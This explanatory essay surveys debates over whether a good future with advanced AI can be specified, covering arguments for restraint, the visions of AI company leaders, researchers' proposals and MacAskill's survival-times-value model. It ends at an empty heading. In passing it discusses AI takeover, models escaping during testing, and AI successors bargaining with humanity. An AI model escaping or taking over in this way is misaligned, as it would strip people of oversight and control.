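# Can a good long-run future with advanced AI be specified in advance, and do unknown benefits justify deploying it?

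## What does it mean to specify a good future with AI?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says the leading AI companies want to build systems general enough to do anything a person can do. Researchers, philosophers and legislators disagree about whether anyone should deploy such systems, meaning put them to work in the world at scale rather than just build or test them. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the systems are. But part of it is about whether anyone can say what a good long-run future with advanced AI would be, or tell whether the world is heading towards one, and what people should do if nobody can.

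In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This rough figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants AI development to pause now.

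In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from what happens if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compares the choice to deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal illness.

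People on both sides can agree on most of the facts. Both may believe that building superintelligence has roughly even odds of going well or badly, and that without it, people alive today will die at the usual ages. They disagree about how to act on those beliefs, and several of the terms they use have narrower meanings than they seem to.

### The terms of the dispute

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Many authors also use the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, for AI at roughly the human level. Definitions vary. Bensinger and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military and economic ones. The organisers of a 2025 public statement against superintelligence, whose text appears in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentioned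 only cognitive tasks. Bostrom does not distinguish between AGI and superintelligence because nothing in his paper depends on the difference, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to get the benefits from less capable systems.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) deliberately uses the word "humanity", whereas Bostrom's 2013 definition, which it quotes in a footnote, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". The difference matters because if machines replaced people and went on to build something valuable, humanity would have lost everything even though intelligent life from Earth had carried on.

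Humanity could also lose its potential even if everyone survives, through lock-in, an arrangement of values or power so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. An obvious case is a dictatorship that no longer needs anyone's cooperation because its police and army are machines. Well-meaning people could also cause lock-in. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals, notes that attitudes that seemed obviously right a century ago now look monstrous, so fixing today's values in place could be a civilisation-wide moral error.

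*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. Transition risk, which Bostrom named step risk, is the one-off risk of creating superintelligence. Background risk, or state risk, builds up each year that superintelligence does not exist, from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. At the essay's illustrative rate of a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce transition risk, but it also prolongs humanity's exposure to background risk.

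How much each of these weighs depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. If governments delayed superintelligence by ten years, some 620 million people would die in the meantime at the present rate. On a person-affecting view, the main harm of the delay is the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. On an impersonal view, the decade is short compared with the future at stake, and even a small cut in the risk of extinction might justify it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they lowered existential risk. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view instead, which is a large part of why it supports much less delay. In the online discussion of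 the paper, he wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse that view as correct, though it might form part of a more plausible mixture.

### Describing, choosing and verifying

"Specifying a good future" can mean describing such a future, choosing actions that make it more likely, or checking along the way that people are still on course for it.

Parents may want their baby to have a good adult life without being able to describe that life. They don't know whether it will include children, music or a move to another continent, and any detailed description they wrote would probably be wrong. They still know many things to do, such as vaccinating her, reading to her and keeping her out of the road. They can also check her progress to some extent from her school reports and her mood, though a contented ten-year-old may grow into a miserable thirty-year-old. Another couple has a complete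 description of their daughter's future, in which she takes over the family dental practice. They can track her progress through her exam results, but their pushing drives her out of dentistry for good.

So a person doesn't need a description to choose well, and even a perfect description and a good way of measuring progress don't guarantee good choices. The comparison with parents fails in one respect. Parents know that vaccination helps because many children have already grown up. Nobody has watched a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence, so anyone who claims to know which actions help has to argue from theory and partial historical parallels.

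Even people whose job is to study the question report little success in describing a good future with AI. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that many companies say they want to build AGI, but nobody has a picture of how humans would then live ethically alongside trillions of AI beings. He added that he has "no clue what that good society looks like". David Duvenaud convened a workshop on the subject in July 2025, with a day of talks on inequality, competition between states and the future of democratic institutions. Afterwards, he said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. He also said that the main forces at work are not a total mystery, and that historical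 parallels help in thinking about them.

Duvenaud's word "trajectory" covers both the route and the destination. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds the bigger gap in accounts of the route, because most of the proposals it surveys lack a theory of transition. They describe a destination but skip the period in which AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for coordination are unfinished and it is unsettled who will hold power. Other proposals set out conditions or procedures instead of a destination, such as a right to leave any community, which their proponents expect to produce good outcomes of a kind nobody can yet list.

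It is also hard to verify that a future with AI is going well, for reasons Duvenaud gave in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects that advanced AI will probably look very good for the average person in the short run, as most goods and services get cheaper and services improve, and that things may stay more or less fine for a long time. Meanwhile, humans would come to resemble a useless head of state in a machine economy they do not understand, run by parties that need not think humans deserve good outcomes. Duvenaud says he has no conclusive story in which this ends badly. But prices and the quality of services would steadily improve during those years whether or not it did, so tracking them would not reveal the outcome. It would be more useful to measure who could still overrule whom, but that is much harder.

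### The argument for restraint

Restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or prohibiting the development or deployment of advanced AI. The argument that ignorance justifies restraint has four premises.

1. Nobody has specified a good future with advanced AI well enough to aim at it.
2. Nobody can verify in advance that a given path leads to such a future.
3. The harm that advanced AI might do is irreversible.
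4. Benefits that nobody can specify do not outweigh a risk of such harm.
5. Therefore nobody should deploy advanced AI.

Premises 1 and 2 alone forbid very little, since people marry, emigrate and found companies without meeting either standard. The premises become a serious constraint when a step is irreversible. As long as people can undo a step, they can check as they go and turn back if they were wrong. Only a check made beforehand can prevent an irreversible mistake, and premise 2 rules out that check.

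Not everyone who favours restraint relies on this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think they know quite well that the path leads to extinction, and most of their case consists of reasons for believing so. But they also hold that ignorance would be enough to justify restraint. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page that accompanies their book, they write that a reader who can say no more than "maybe it's fifty-fifty" already has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. Irving's position is closer to the argument above, since his 50% reflects questions that nobody has settled.

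The argument's opponents dispute different parts of it. MacAskill accepts half of premise 1: he agrees that nobody has described a good society with advanced AI, but denies that people need a description to have something to aim at. They could aim for an intermediate state, which he calls viatopia, from which a very good future is within reach, whatever that future turns out to be. He also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, the very rapid growth in AI capabilities that he thinks may come soon.

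Premise 2 matters less to anyone who expects to correct mistakes in time. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, recommends practical efforts to reduce the undesirable effects of AI as they emerge. This approach doesn't require a guarantee in advance. It works for harms that emerge gradually and stay correctable, so its defenders also need to answer premise 3.

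*Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating* objects to the use of premise 3. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, this would be an absolute and permanent disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the whole long-run future would not be lost, because intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how existential risk is defined. A reader who cares about "Earth-originating intelligent life" can find it plausible, while one who cares about humanity will think that it concedes the point.

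Bostrom denies that premise 4 applies, because he thinks he can at least partly specify the benefits. They include cures for all diseases, therapies that return the old and sick to youthful health, and the regrowth of lost neurons in people with Alzheimer's disease. People can recognise these as benefits without describing the good society, because they already agree that dying of Alzheimer's disease is bad.

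Bostrom also objects to an unstated assumption in the numbered argument. The step from premise 4 to the conclusion assumes that not deploying is comparatively safe. He replies that there is no risk-free baseline, since people keep dying and background risk keeps accumulating, and he expects that risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear. Several writers make the same point from the impersonal side. The Persuasion essay warns that hampering AI could deprive humanity of the tools it needs against asteroids and runaway climate change. *Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* makes the stronger claim that without AI, a prosperous long-term future is so much less likely that it is practically out of reach. A defender of restraint can add the assumption as an explicit premise, but would then need to argue for it.

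### What "do not deploy" could mean

The conclusion can be a permanent ban, a delay until someone meets stated conditions, or a refusal to deploy existing systems.

The premises give the least support to a permanent ban. Premises 1 and 2 are about what people know now, so if research can remedy that ignorance, they are reasons to wait for the research. They support a permanent ban only if the ignorance can't be remedied. A ban that later generations could not lift would also be a form of lock-in, leading to a future that nobody has specified, so the argument would count against it too. Few of the leading advocates want a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

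The premises fit a conditional delay much better. One example is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published under the heading *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Neither condition requires anyone to describe a good future. Someone persuaded by premise 1 would also want a condition about describing a good future, and it is hard to say what would satisfy it.

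People also disagree about whether a conditional delay would stay conditional. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a world that stopped AI development is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to scare off investors and end the momentum, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. If wolajacy's forecast is right, a delay would become something like a permanent ban that nobody voted for. This matters now because legislators in the United States and Britain are considering bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

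The most literal reading of the conclusion is to refuse to deploy a system that has already been built. It is the only one of the three readings that lets laboratories continue their work. Bostrom accepts a short version of this. For many settings of his model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, while the finished system is available for study. Whether refusing to deploy is enough depends on when irreversible harm could begin. If a system can do no lasting damage until it is deployed, withholding it fully satisfies premise 3. If it could escape during testing, or if a thief or hostile state could steal it, the danger begins before deployment, and the same premises are reasons not to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares would intervene even earlier, by banning research into better AI algorithms.

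## What descriptions of a good future exist, and how complete are they?

The argument for restraint starts from the claim that nobody has specified a good future with advanced AI well enough to aim at it. The heads of three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each published a vision of such a future, and researchers have proposed many more. Most of these visions cover health and wealth in much more detail than who would be in charge.

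### What the heads of the companies describe

The most detailed of the three is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagines AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he considers the five to ten years after it arrives. His main prediction is that biology and medicine would advance as far in that time as human scientists would otherwise have taken them in 50 to 100 years.

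Amodei bases this on how biology has progressed. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. A handful of researchers make most of these discoveries, often long after they first became possible. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent limits discovery and that enough talent could speed it up tenfold. He doubts that it could do so a hundredfold, because experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time and many must be done one after another.

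The results he expects include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He is less confident about economics. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's income per head in five to ten years. At that rate it would take about ten years, because his starting figure of about $2,000 a head would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and China's figure was roughly $13,000 when he wrote.

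Amodei is even less confident about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He expects people to find meaning in relationships and difficult pursuits, but he thinks human labour will eventually lose its economic value and that nobody has done a good job of envisioning what comes next. He suggests one possibility, an economy of AI systems that give resources to humans according to what the AIs think deserves reward. He does not discuss whether those AIs might have interests of their own.

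Amodei has since addressed some of the politics. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks, and turns to the dangerous period before that. Five months later, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) suggested that taxes on companies or capital gains could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. It also suggested that judges or a legal review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that anyone facing legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. He thinks neither governments nor companies, including those in his own industry, can safely have full control of AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as uncomfortable with how much power has concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight,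 almost by accident". He leaves it to society as a whole to decide what a good life would consist of, and says policy can at best give it time to do so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a shorter description in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and writes that with those two things "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. Most of the disputed questions fall under governance. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world gets rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before, and a new social contract to emerge gradually. He suggests first solving alignment, meaning guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want in the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad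 bounds", but he does not say what the bounds are or how society would choose them.

Altman is also reassured that humans are hard-wired to care about other people and not very much about machines, because he thinks this will keep people useful to one another. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, the same trait would make it easy to mistreat them. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

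Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. *After AGI*, the Foresight Institute's announcement of a 2026 workshop, summarises his vision as a scientific renaissance that eliminates all disease and brings radical abundance.

The 2026 survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups all three men with Elon Musk in a "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus. It treats those benefits as valuable but argues that they leave the hard questions unanswered. A world in which AI cures cancer and changes little else is probably unstable, because someone will push the technology further. Abundance also can't supply everyone with positional goods, such as the best house on a lake, because their value lies in having more than other people.

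This criticism fits Altman better than Amodei, who has at least proposed ways to divide power. But Amodei says little about status, except that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. This may reassure someone who worries about being worse than an AI at chess, but it doesn't settle rivalries between humans.

### Five visions from researchers

The survey takes the medical and material benefits as a baseline and looks at proposals for how people and AIs would then live together. It sorts these proposals into five overlapping groups, which its author thinks people can combine.

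Some writers expect abundance to make cooperation more attractive than conflict. If AI makes everyone vastly richer, people would gain little by fighting for a larger share and would risk losing what they have. AI agents could also find trading partners, check facts and negotiate with very little effort, so many deals that now fall through would go ahead. All this assumes that defence stays cheaper than attack, that no single party pulls far ahead, and that people value each further gain less as they get richer.

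How much abundance discourages war depends on how people value those gains, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two equally rich countries can fight a war in which the winner takes everything, the loser falls to bare subsistence, and the fighting costs nothing. If a country values every doubling of its wealth equally, it gains from fighting at twice subsistence when its chance of winning is above 50%, but at a thousand times subsistence it needs a chance above about 91%. If it values every extra dollar equally, it never needs better than even odds, however rich it becomes. Even if most parties have the right preferences, they may compete for position before the abundance arrives, according to the survey. Bargaining also tends to preserve the advantages the powerful start with.

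Liberal pluralists hold that nobody may impose a way of life on anyone else, not even a superintelligent AI that is sure it has found the right values. Everyone would have a right to leave any community. This right assumes that leaving is still possible when some parties are far more capable than others, and it is unclear who would enforce the right. The enforcer must be able to overrule every community, so nobody can be free to leave the enforcer's own jurisdiction. Classical liberals give that job to the state, but a state might be too weak to restrain the AI systems it had to control. Someone could also evade the right by creating digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go.

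Advocates of waypoint futures think it is too early to choose a permanent arrangement. They would first aim for a state that keeps options open, such as MacAskill's viatopia or a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity works out its values. They assume that what people learn in the meantime is worth the delay, and that humanity can become safe without making large irreversible decisions. But becoming safe probably requires deciding how to govern the world, whether to settle space and which AI systems to deploy, the same decisions they want to postpone. It is also unclear who would decide that the reflection had finished.

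Some more pessimistic writers doubt that humans will stay in control. They hope for a bargain in which AI successors take most of the universe and leave humanity a limited part to flourish in. Humans would need something to bargain with, and while they still control AI development, they could refuse to release a system that won't agree to terms. An AI might also honour a deal with humans to show other powerful AIs that it is trustworthy. But people would have to know that the AI meant to honour the deal. If they understood its intentions well enough to know that, they could probably build an AI that shared their aims, so they wouldn't need the bargain.

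The remaining proposals would have AIs work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act on it. In one version, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a single process looks for strong agreement across humanity and halts if it finds none. In another, each person has an AI that represents their considered wishes and bargains with everyone else's. Both versions assume that AIs can infer these wishes without distorting them, and nobody knows how to check that they have. Neither version settles whether the wishes of animals or digital minds count. The second version has the further weakness that if nearly everyone is making the same moral mistake, their AIs will faithfully represent it.

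A few proposals fit none of the five groups. In a "stratified utopia", people divide the cosmos by distance. Those who care most about family, parties and sacred places mainly want the Earth and its surroundings, while a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness can use distant galaxies. Each side could get about 99% of what it wants, as long as neither controls the division. Other writers want humans to keep making all the important decisions and use AI as a tool.

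All of these descriptions are incomplete in a different way from the company leaders' visions. They cover power at length but include almost nothing about what an ordinary day would be like, which the survey treats as a separate exercise. Most are vague about whether humans would still make the important decisions or merely live well in a world that smarter systems run. They also tend to treat AI systems as tools or threats, and either leave aside the question of the systems' moral standing or assume an answer without stating it.

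### Destinations, processes and the transition

Of the survey's five visions, a bargain with AI successors is a destination, because it permanently fixes the structure of the future. Liberal pluralism, waypoint futures and cooperation through abundance are processes, or "generators" in the survey's terms.

People who describe a good future as a specific destination succeed only if the world reaches it, and they may be willing to close off other options to get there. Those who describe a process instead, as liberal pluralists do, succeed as long as later generations can still correct their course, even if the resulting world would look strange to anyone alive now. The premise that nobody has specified a good future is therefore much more damaging to the first view, since liberal pluralists never claimed to know what people would do with their freedom.

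However, processes need protection, and that protection can itself become a form of lock-in. For example, a rule against permanent rules has to be close to permanent itself. The survey suggests treating such rules like a constitution, which people can amend with broad agreement but not easily. This helps, though the survey acknowledges that if a rule is hard enough to change, it is in practice locked in.

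The lack of a theory of transition is a problem for both destinations and processes, because each vision depends on something people have to secure while AI is still advancing. Cooperation through abundance needs power to stay dispersed until the new ways of coordinating are ready. Pluralists need an enforcer that works before anyone is strong enough to ignore it. Humans have the most to bargain with before they release the AI. Extrapolation requires people to trust the designers of the process, who have to get it right before it takes over. Even a stable and attractive end state can become unreachable if someone seizes power before it begins.

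People disagree about which future to aim for partly because they disagree about facts. Those who mainly fear that terrorists or rogue states will misuse AI tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who mainly fear lock-in want it spread out. Anyone who expects attack to be easier than defence has a reason to settle for a single benevolent authority, even if they dislike the idea. Better evidence about weapons and defences could therefore narrow the range of futures people favour without anyone changing their values. The disagreement is also partly philosophical, since letting one system work out the answer for everybody makes more sense if moral truths exist and a capable enough reasoner can discover them.

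### What the workshops found

After hearing several speakers discuss parts of a trajectory, Duvenaud judged that nobody had proposed an especially plausible one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether decent people could compete with "locusts", meaning agents that want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued, in work with Allan Dafoe, that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which two competing states can reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare. Richard Ngo accepted that future beings would be very unequal and suggested modelling good relations between them on those between parents and children.

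These talks discussed forces that would shape a trajectory but did not propose one. Duvenaud said afterwards that he wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. The best plan he could identify was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. Because the talks lasted only a day and didn't require anyone to write down a complete path, they are weak evidence that no good path exists, but better evidence that the field has not yet described one.

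He and his colleagues arranged a second workshop for December 2025 in San Diego, on culture, economics and governance after AGI. The Foresight Institute planned its own for 2026 in Seoul, with about 50 researchers. They were to spend the morning on the conditions needed for the company leaders' visions to come true, and the afternoon on what a great future would look like beyond "today but richer and healthier". The organisers planned to publish a map of the gaps between powerful AI and widely shared flourishing. They described the path from one to the other as some of the least explored work in the field, so they evidently did not think anyone had answered Duvenaud yet.

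### Why disasters are easier to agree on than ideals

People with very different values can agree that extinction, mass suffering and permanent loss of control would be terrible, because these would take away what nearly every plan for life depends on. A monk and a racing driver want different lives, but both need to be alive and free to live them. Describing an ideal future is harder to do in a way everyone accepts, because it requires choosing between such plans. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated this with a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and the reader's parents, and asked whether one kind of life was really best for all of them.

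Agreement about what counts as a disaster is also limited. Some writers, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, would welcome a future in which humanity hands the universe over to flourishing AI successors, but to most people that sounds like a catastrophe. The survey leaves out such visions because people disagree so deeply about whether they are positive.

Agreeing on which futures to avoid also gives little guidance on which to pursue. Ruling out extinction and dictatorship still leaves an enormous range of futures, many of them mediocre.

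Past utopias give reason to be cautious about describing a good future in detail. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) has a six-hour working day, free hospitals and considerable religious tolerance, but also slaves, internal travel permits and the death penalty for repeated adultery. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), all citizens in the year 2000 receive the same income, but the state drafts them into an industrial army from age 21 to 45 and puts anyone who refuses to work in solitary confinement on bread and water.

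These books now read so badly partly because moral attitudes have changed since they came out. But later readers mostly still like the parts in which the author removed a hardship, such as overwork or untreated illness, and dislike the parts in which he decided how everyone should live. Two books can't establish a rule, but a poll by Holden Karnofsky fits the pattern. He asked people which of several imagined utopias they would like to live in, and the one built around individual freedom did much better than the less liberal ones.

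If that pattern holds, the company leaders' lists of cures should age better than any detailed plan for society, though parts of them may still age badly. Amodei expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease and perhaps much mental illness, though he concedes that screening for complex traits will be controversial. Readers in 2130 may find that passage as uncomfortable as readers today find the slavery in More's *Utopia*, or they may wonder why anyone hesitated to screen embryos.

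### Technologies that nobody described in advance

One argument against requiring a description in advance is that nobody described a good society with electricity, cars or the internet before people adopted them, and most people are glad to have them. Altman appeals to this history when he says that people found new things to do after the industrial revolution and will do so again. Amodei points out that civilisation has already got through the shifts from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless, and that they couldn't have pictured how a modern economy provides for everyone. If they had insisted on a description first, they would have turned down farming, and their best description would have been wrong.

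The comparison works well for technologies that people can adopt piecemeal and correct later. Drivers killed many people before governments required seat belts, and leaded petrol poisoned children for decades before governments banned it. These were terrible harms, but each country could change its rules and learn from the others. Many uses of AI are like this, including tutoring, paperwork and drug design. Amodei uses aviation as his example for regulating even the most capable current models. He wants authorities to test each model and to block or reverse its release if it isn't safe enough.

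It works less well for AI that could replace the people who are meant to do the correcting. None of the earlier shifts Amodei lists took away people's ability to withhold their work. During industrialisation, governments needed workers, who could strike, and soldiers, who could refuse to fire. Much of what later generations like about industrial society, from shorter hours to the vote, came from people with that leverage. Amodei himself expects that in the long run AI will become so cheap and effective that human labour no longer matters to the economy, and he warns that an automated army might obey orders that human soldiers would refuse.

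The survey gives other reasons to think advanced AI is a special case. Some parties may become so much more capable than the rest that courts and treaties designed for rough equals stop working, and early decisions may be impossible to reverse. On geopolitics, Amodei himself compares AI to nuclear weapons, and he thinks it may change more than they did. Governments built nuclear weapons without describing a good society that had them, but they did not put them on sale and wait to see how people would adapt.

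## If humanity survives, is a good future likely or a narrow target?

It matters less that nobody can describe a good future if good futures are common. If nearly every future in which humanity survives goes about as well as it could, "don't go extinct and don't let a tyrant take over" is enough of a description. But if only a few of those futures come close to the best, people who follow that rough instruction will probably miss most of what they could have had, and they may never notice.

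### Survival times value

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is S × F. S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless. A takeover by an AI with worthless goals would count as such a catastrophe even if some people survived. F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. Value is measured on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, roughly the best one in ten thousand of the ways things could go, is 1.

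MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80% chance of survival and a future that achieves 10% of the feasible value (F) if humanity survives, figures he describes as close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10. Raising F to 100% would add 0.72, which is 36 times the 0.02 gained by making survival certain.

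The *Supplement* (2025) from Forethought, the research organisation behind the series, gives a range for that ratio from 1.9, for 65% survival and 50% of the value, to 9,801, for 99% and 1%. The shortfall in value is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. With Irving's 50% chance of survival and MacAskill's 10% of the value, the ratio is still nine. Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident of extinction that their S may well be below 10%, which would reverse the comparison. MacAskill acknowledges in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series, that his argument fails for people who think doom very likely. He quotes much lower estimates of the risk there. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the risk of extinction this century at about 4%, superforecasters put it at 1%, and the philosopher Toby Ord put total existential risk at 16%.

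The worlds that people rescue may also be worse than average. Forethought imagines two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. Anyone who learns they have averted a catastrophe should be 95% sure they live in the badly run world. The expected value of the future they saved is then 1.9%, down from the 10% they would have assumed beforehand. There are also arguments in the other direction, and Forethought calls the matter debatable.

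### How a pleasant future could lose most of its value

In "No Easy Eutopia", the second essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how many surviving futures would be near-best if nobody tried much harder than today to find out what is best and bring it about. Call a future near-best if it achieves more than half the value of the best feasible one. (The two authors call that "mostly great" and keep "near-best" for 90%.)

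"No Easy Eutopia" begins with a future that would delight most people. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have stopped, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. The paper calls this common-sense utopia and argues that it could still fall far short of the best possible future.

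For example, the law could treat digital minds in two ways, neither of which is safe on every reasonable moral view. It could treat them as software, which would let their owners edit and delete them at will. That may be a wrong on a vast scale even if the minds enjoy their work. It could instead give them votes, but they could soon outnumber human voters and take over the government, which would be a disaster if human values have a special importance.

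The size of the population raises a similar problem. If total happiness is what counts, a small society of blissful people achieves only a tiny fraction of the value it could have. If only happiness above some threshold counts, a huge society of brief, mildly pleasant lives could be worse than no society at all. People also disagree about what makes a life go well. At present this disagreement hardly matters, because curing a disease helps on any theory. But a civilisation that could design minds could fill the galaxy with beings in permanent bliss who have no friends and never learn anything. Some philosophers would consider that ideal and others almost worthless.

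The inhabitants of these futures might be satisfied and not notice the mistake, just as people in many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. Today, a strict opponent of abortion thinks the world permits more than 70 million killings a year, and an animal advocate thinks tens of billions of animals live in misery on farms. If either is right, the present world has lost much of its value in a way that most people don't notice.

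### Multiplying the factors

A single error can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, each rated from 0 to 1. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a future to the life of someone with a good job, a happy marriage and severe chronic pain.

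They also try a version in which each of five independent factors is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If that last figure counts as the value of the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures achieve more than half of it.

This pessimistic result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think more carefully than most about population. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 0.17 and about 13% of futures would be near-best, a much larger share than if the factors were independent. However, the model is too optimistic in one respect. No factor can be negative, so even the worst future is no worse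 than extinction.

### Does value keep growing with resources?

A common-sense utopia could be nearly as good as the best possible future or almost worthless by comparison, depending on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good. Civilisation could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even using every galaxy would not be enough, because they expect a few uses of matter and energy to be far more valuable than all the rest, and a near-best future would have to devote most of its resources to those uses.

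Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system, a conclusion many people find unacceptable.

One way to avoid this is to put a ceiling on value, but the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would change little in practice, because the universe is so large that humanity's contribution is probably tiny, and over such a small range a curve that flattens out is almost a straight line.

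Even then, the result depends on how one adds up good and bad. Suppose that x star systems full of good things are worth x/(1 + x), so one is worth half the maximum of 1, and that x star systems full of bad things are worth −x/(1 + x). Suppose also that a civilisation fills 10²² star systems, one of which is terrible. Someone who values the good and the bad separately gets almost 1 for the good and −½ for the bad. The total is just under ½, so a single bad star system stops this future from being near-best. Someone who subtracts the bad star systems from the good ones before applying the formula gets almost 1.

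Only the last of these views makes a near-best future easy to reach, and it has strange implications. On that view, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of joy, the total is 0, and adding a single happy star system raises it to a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a view that makes near-best futures easy to reach is unlikely to be correct.

They show that such a view has drawbacks, but it's less clear that these are worse than those of a linear view, on which a tiny chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed utopia. As they point out, someone who holds a linear view can still think it wrong to take that gamble. They also consider only theories that rank every pair of futures, which they admit is a very substantive assumption. Anyone who thinks some futures can't be compared has no single figure for F.

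Spreading one's confidence across several moral theories doesn't help much either, because the result depends on how the theories are put on a common scale. The paper compares a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One scale makes the safe option far better, another makes the two nearly equal, and a third strongly favours the ambitious option.

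### Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile

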